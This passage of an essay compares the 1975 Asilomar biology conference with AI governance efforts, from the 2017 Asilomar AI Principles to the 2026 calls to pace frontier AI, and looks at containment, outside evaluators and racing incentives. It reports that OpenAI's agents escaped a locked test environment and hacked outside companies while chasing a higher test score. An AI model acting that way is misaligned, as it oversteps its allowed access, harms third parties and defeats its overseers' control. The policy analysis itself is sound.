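
The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains five principles on research, including its funding and culture, thirteen on "Ethics and Values", and five on longer-term issues such as catastrophic risk and superintelligence. The "Ethics and Values" group covers topics such as safety, privacy, shared prosperity and autonomous weapons. By early 2026, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*. The institute has since called the list one of the most influential sets of AI governance principles. As rules, the principles have little in common with what the biologists produced.

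| | 1975 conference | 2017 conference |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Named classes of experiment, three of them ruled out for the time being | General aims for AI research, AI systems and their effects on society |
| Precautions | Four levels of containment, matched to estimated risk | "Strict" or "commensurate" measures, with no levels or thresholds |
| Enforcement | From 1976, NIH attached stricter rules to its grants | None |
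| Pause | A seven-month moratorium before the meeting | None until the institute asked for one in 2023 |
| Approval | Votes from the floor, with four or five people against the final text | A survey, with at least 90 percent support for each principle |

Under Principle 22, systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". A company that wanted to build a system that could rewrite and improve its own code in 2017 would have had to decide for itself whether the principle applied, which measures were strict enough, and whether it had taken them. In 1975, a biologist who wanted to clone frog DNA could look up which safety measures the experiment required.

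Principle 5, Race Avoidance, comes closest to self-governance: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It does not identify the standards or suggest who should write them. Slate Star Codex describes participants discussing two teams equally close to superintelligence, each tempted to skip safety testing because the winner might gain everything. The attendees who had thought about this saw a need for regulation within countries and cooperation between them. The published principle calls for cooperation but does not mention regulation. The attendees, mostly Americans and Europeans, also realised that they had few contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. The 1975 conference, by contrast, had included a Soviet delegation.

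Principle 4, a call for a culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency", was also easy to ignore. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld details of how it had trained the model. Quartz reports that the company cited the "competitive landscape" as well as safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken at the 2017 conference. Nobody could penalise his company for the secrecy, and a developer could argue that withholding the details was itself a safety measure.

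Tegmark concedes that some of the principles sound about as controversial as praising motherhood, but argues that many have "real teeth", which people can see by negating them. Anyone who declares that superintelligence is impossible violates principle 19, and anyone who calls research on existential risk a total waste violates principle 21. These examples show that the principles have content, which plenty of AI researchers would have disputed in 2017. But the content in both examples is about what people should believe, so a company could sincerely accept both principles and change nothing in its laboratory.

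The institute described the principles as "aspirational goals" from the start, so it would be unfair to call the list a failed rulebook. The participants also had no equivalent of the small set of procedures that most of the biologists recognised as the source of the danger. Lin called the exercise standard-setting "in a field that has no cohesive identity", in a Gizmodo article quoted by Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. The conference probably did more to make safety research respectable than to govern anyone's conduct.

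### The pause letter of March 2023

The biologists paused before they met and wrote rules, whereas the institute called for a pause only after its conference had produced principles. On 22 March 2023, six years after the conference and about a week after the release of GPT-4, it published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Companies and independent experts were to use the time to develop shared safety protocols. As Blue and Hogan recount, the letter began by citing the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar AI Principles, in particular the principle that advanced AI should be planned for with "commensurate care and resources". The institute argued that this planning was not happening, in effect admitting that six years of voluntary principles had not been enough.

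The 2023 letter has attracted 31,810 signatures, but no leading AI company paused. The biologists' moratorium had been much easier to observe because it was narrow and a conference was already planned. The letter asked competing companies to suspend the work their businesses depended on. Outsiders would also have struggled to tell whether a new system exceeded the letter's threshold, GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed how it made that model.

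Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who study the harms of AI, objected to the letter's whole approach. They replied that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the software could do and drew attention away from the companies that built it and profited from it.

Tegmark later said the letter was partly meant to start a public conversation about existential risk, and it was more successful at that. Two months after it appeared, Altman joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in backing a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", while his company continued its work on AI.

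### Did the process serve the institute and the industry?

Blue and Hogan see the conference, the principles and the letter as one process. They argue that it kept the public out, strengthened the industry's control over how AI is governed, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority.

The charge about longtermism is partly right, because the organisers did want to put superintelligence on the agenda. Slate Star Codex describes a programme that placed more respectable topics around an afternoon on superintelligence, so that researchers could tell their friends they had come for something else. Tegmark is pleased that participants adopted principles on existential risk that they would never have accepted in Puerto Rico. But only five of the 23 principles are about longer-term issues, and participants also spent half a day on jobs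 and the economy and another half day on law, policy and ethics.

Blue and Hogan's complaint that the principles neglect existing harms is too broad. They point out that the privacy principle covers data people generate but not data others collect about them. The next principle partly fills this gap by restricting uses of AI on personal data that unreasonably curtail liberty. Their case is stronger on discrimination and environmental damage, which no principle names, although researchers had already documented both. The longer-term dangers were also easier to call distant in 2017 than they are now.

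Blue and Hogan are mostly right about public participation. The institute advertises "invite-only conferences" in *Asilomar AI Principles*, a short profile on its website. It posted videos of most sessions and let anyone sign or discuss the principles online, but only after the participants had settled the text. Blue and Hogan weaken their case by listing Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among those "conspicuously absent", since Conn's page places her in the group photograph. Another critic, Kate Crawford, spoke on the law panel, and the heads of civil liberties and disarmament work at two large rights organisations spoke on the policy panel. These people were still invited experts, and they could not stand in for the workers, patients or defendants whom AI systems affect.

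Ten months after the conference, the institute hosted two critics of this approach on its podcast. In the episode, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017), Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, said that scientists who gather to assess a risk tend to frame it so that the solution is technical. With superintelligence, he said, the answer was normally "more AI not less AI". Maynard, a risk researcher who had attended the conference, said he had met technologists who worried about the dangers of AI but did not want to tell the public because they feared this would lead to restrictions on their research. His account is fairly direct evidence of the attitude that Blue and Hogan describe, though he did not say how many people held it.

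Blue and Hogan contrast the publicly funded biologists of 1975 with a conference full of people who had a financial interest in AI. They quote Paul Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-governance. The attendance list, which includes executives from Google, DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI, supports their point about industry control, as does the text of the principles. None of the 23 principles provides for a regulator or a penalty, and the third is only that there should be "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers.

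The institute's later conduct is harder to fit into Blue and Hogan's account. An organisation that wanted to protect the industry would hardly have asked it to stop its most valuable work. The 2023 letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to one, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that it left the industry in charge. That October the institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, called for three specific US policies on AI, including licensing. In 2025 the institute sought a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". More than 106,000 people have signed that statement. It does not explain how to measure public support, but it gives the public a say over whether the technology should exist at all, which the 2017 principles did not.

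By February 2026 Tegmark was arguing that people's safety and rights should not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that legislators should write the limits into law. The change is clearest on weapons. In 2017 the participants agreed only that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided". The Future of Life Institute reports that in September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged governments to start negotiating a binding treaty that November.

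## How far the comparison with AI holds

Two years before the Future of Life Institute met at Asilomar, Katja Grace studied the 1975 conference in detail for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on risks from AI. In *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), she asked how similar it was to efforts to prepare for advanced AI, how well it had worked, and what those efforts could learn from it. People sometimes cited the conference as a case of scientists heading off a danger, and MIRI wanted to check whether that was true.

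Grace used published histories and interviews with Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had helped organise the conference, and George Church, a Harvard geneticist who had not attended. A fourth interviewee, Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, helped her identify six features that made AI safety work look unpromising. The danger was unfamiliar, few eminent scientists worried about it, and the predictions were complicated. The precautions might be useless if the danger never came, people would get little feedback on whether the precautions were working, and the work had to start at least 15 years ahead of the danger.

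Grace found that recombinant DNA shared four of these features to a fair degree. The danger was new, although less strange than total unemployment or government by machines. Biologists had to assess it with speculative arguments from several disciplines. They could not safely learn by trial and error, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. And if the danger was not real, most of their precautions had little value beyond making laboratories generally safer.

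The cases differ on the other two features. Eminent biologists led the effort in 1975, whereas AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk in 2015. The biologists were also dealing with experiments that people were about to do. Baltimore told Grace that the participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away.

Both of these differences have since narrowed. By July 2026, the chief scientists of several AI companies had publicly warned that AI might outrun human control, and AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Judged by Grace's list, AI looks more like recombinant DNA now than it did when she wrote. But she chose the list to judge whether early safety work was worth attempting, and whether competitors will keep to a rule depends on other things, such as money and the chance of getting caught.

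The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because fields are larger and competition is more intense. In *America in a Test Tube 7*, an article on an Israeli science site, Avi Blizovsky (2026) prefers the Cambridge dispute to the conference as a lesson for AI because residents there won a role in overseeing the research. The precedent can be useful even where the cases differ, since people can check whether the conditions that helped in the 1970s are present in AI.

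### Who does the work and who pays

Most of the biologists worked at universities with public funding, while the most capable AI models come from companies that must earn a return for investors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the share of the stock market tied to AI at roughly 40 percent. In early November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing for what could be the largest initial public offering ever.

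Commercial involvement does not always undermine voluntary rules. Grace reports that companies apparently always followed the NIH Guidelines, although nothing obliged them to, and did so more rigorously than most academic institutions. They had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. But a drug company that met the containment rules could still do its experiment and sell the result, whereas pacing would require an AI company to delay its product. Berg also told Grace that people lost interest in banning the research once recombinant DNA had commercial prospects. Something similar could easily happen with AI, where commercial interests are already enormous.

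### The hazard and its containment

The 1974 letter described two types of experiment precisely enough for most biologists to know whether their own work was included. Nobody has an equally good description of the AI work that companies should slow. Westover and Sheffield (2026) attempt one in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* by classifying how companies use computing power. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently, that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work, and that covers activities whose reduction would substantially slow AI progress.

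Counting everything an AI company does would meet all of these requirements but would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield therefore exempt some work, and where the boundary is unclear, they would rather count something harmless than miss something that speeds up progress. This is sensible, but it leaves far more room for argument than a list of forbidden plasmids.

The evidence of danger from AI is stronger than any the biologists had. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and reached the internet. According to Axios, they hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across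 the industry, including at Anthropic.

That incident is also the best reason to doubt that containment can do for AI what it did for recombinant DNA. A locked test environment roughly corresponds to physical containment, and it failed because the agents found a way out, whereas a bacterium may leak from a laboratory but does not search for gaps in the procedures. AI also has no established counterpart to biological containment, which was itself imperfect. Grace notes that the weakened *E. coli* was less crippled than its designers believed.

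She also shows why partial containment may not be enough. Suppose dangerous organisms escape about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. That halves the harm if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if a single outbreak would destroy civilisation, it only delays the destruction by about a month.

### Whether anyone would notice a breach

A biologist who broke the moratorium would have had to reveal the violation to publish the work. An AI company can train a model and use it internally without publishing anything, so outsiders depend on the access it gives them. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic shared internal data with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and let it interview staff.

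METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The motive is reasonable, but it creates a problem for pacing. Openness helped biologists police one another, but in AI it might also help competitors go faster. Released models are also hard to judge. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

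Another reason to want outside evaluators is that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be, as Berg, Watson and Singer all observed. According to Grace, Robert Pollack, who had objected to Berg's experiment in 1971, said he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own work had been at stake.

AI companies might be prone to the same bias. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. One disagreement does not establish a bias, but outside evaluators are meant to find disagreements of this kind.

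Breaches abroad are even harder to detect or prevent. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, because if they slow by more, Chinese projects will pull ahead. The history of recombinant DNA offers little help here. Western Europe adopted American or British rules fairly readily, but the Soviet Union sent scientists to the 1975 conference while it ran a secret biological weapons programme.

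### Why a lab might race anyway

Two labs can both want a slower pace and still race, as this example shows. Each lab either waits for safety work to catch up or races ahead. The made-up numbers represent how good each outcome is for a lab.

| | Lab B waits | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A waits** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

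If B waits, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by waiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by waiting. So A does better by racing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had waited. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios sees among the AI labs.

Now suppose someone can impose a penalty of 2 on any lab that races. A lab that races alone gets 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 it would get by waiting. If both race, each gets 1 − 2 = −1, and either would do better to wait and get 0. Both labs should therefore wait. Without a penalty, racing adds only 1 to a lab's payoff, so any certain penalty above 1 would be enough. But if inspectors catch only half of the breaches, a penalty of 2 lowers a racing lab's payoff by 1 on average, which only cancels its gain. The penalty therefore has to be larger when breaches are harder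 to detect.

NIH could impose a penalty of this kind from 1976, because a biologist who broke the rules risked losing the grant that paid for the work. No funder has the same power over frontier AI companies, and investors have reason to prefer the company that gets ahead. A government could impose such a penalty, but in 2026 the US president opposed a slowdown.

The example assumes that racing alone is attractive. If a lab's leaders thought it so dangerous that they valued it at 1.5, waiting would be their best choice as long as they trusted the other lab to wait. They would then need assurance about the other lab more than a penalty for racing. This is probably closer to the situation in 1974, when a biologist had little to gain from a secret experiment.

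### The calls for pacing in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI companies could be close to automating AI research. If they succeeded, capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

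This was a much weaker commitment than the 1974 letter, whose signatories stopped the named experiments themselves, because the employees promised no change in their own work. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement helps create "common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. He also wanted the labs to start designing these before the government got involved. Such common knowledge helps somewhat if the labs mainly lack assurance that the others will cooperate, but it will not be enough if they are in a true prisoner's dilemma.

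Amodei went further on 12 September. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents behaving like OpenAI's could cause a catastrophe. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.
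- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

His precedent for the first step is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. For the third step, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he compared a "speed limit" on self-improving AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easier to agree on. Such a ban would be closer to the narrow request of 1974.

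Amodei still thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the institute published its pause letter. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone significantly, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. He argues that researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Applied to Grace's example, this means a short delay is valuable if people can use it to find a better defence.

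His argument about the models is plausible, but it does not fully rebut the 2023 letter. Companies could have started work on the shared safety protocols proposed in the letter, and on access for outside evaluators, without more capable models to study. Both were still missing in 2026.

Three of Dario Amodei's main competitors responded within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to follow Anthropic in admitting evaluators.

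The White House was unsympathetic to calls for an AI slowdown. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes the president as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium because of China and wanted technology companies to take the lead on safety. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a Congress too divided to act. The biologists of 1975 made their rules partly because they expected the government to step in if they failed. AI companies faced some pressure of this kind, since Senator Bernie Sanders was seeking a forced pause, but the people in power were promising to leave them alone.

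David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. He has a point, because OpenAI had paused its model training after the break-in at Hugging Face. But a company that stops briefly after an accident gives up much less than one that slows indefinitely while others continue. Sacks also suspected that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, since they could be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. That is hardly an objection to the rules they might write, because fear of liability also helped persuade the biologists to write theirs.

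Coordination between AI companies soon raised an antitrust problem that the biologists had not faced. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the public endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to do so together, because customers would get less for their money. Amodei had anticipated the difficulty and wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least enable them. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

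In October, Fountain (2026) asked on NPR, in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, whether AI leaders could follow the scientists' example. Fountain called slowing down a collective action problem in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Here & Now covered the same theme a day later in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026). Both were presumably referring to the 1974 moratorium. Fountain's description fits AI well but fits the moratorium less well, because the biologists had much less to lose by waiting.

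### What the companies had done by December

By early December the companies had revealed more about their work but showed little sign of slowing it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Amodei had committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, not to slowing down alone, and METR's 11 weeks of access began a month before his essay, so the estimate does not show that he broke a promise.

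Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and said it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations. These figures could serve as a baseline if companies later agree to slow down.

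In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested something closer to the containment levels of 1975. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal. Each company would adopt "common limits" on its models and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss does not reflect what a model learns in the second stage, when developers train it to solve problems and write code, so a limit based on loss alone could miss important gains.

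Pachocki had published OpenAI's loss figures over several years, and on 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. It is not surprising that the AI companies were still discussing what to measure after twelve weeks. The biologists took seven months to move from their letter to containment rules, though they had stopped the experiments before their discussions began.
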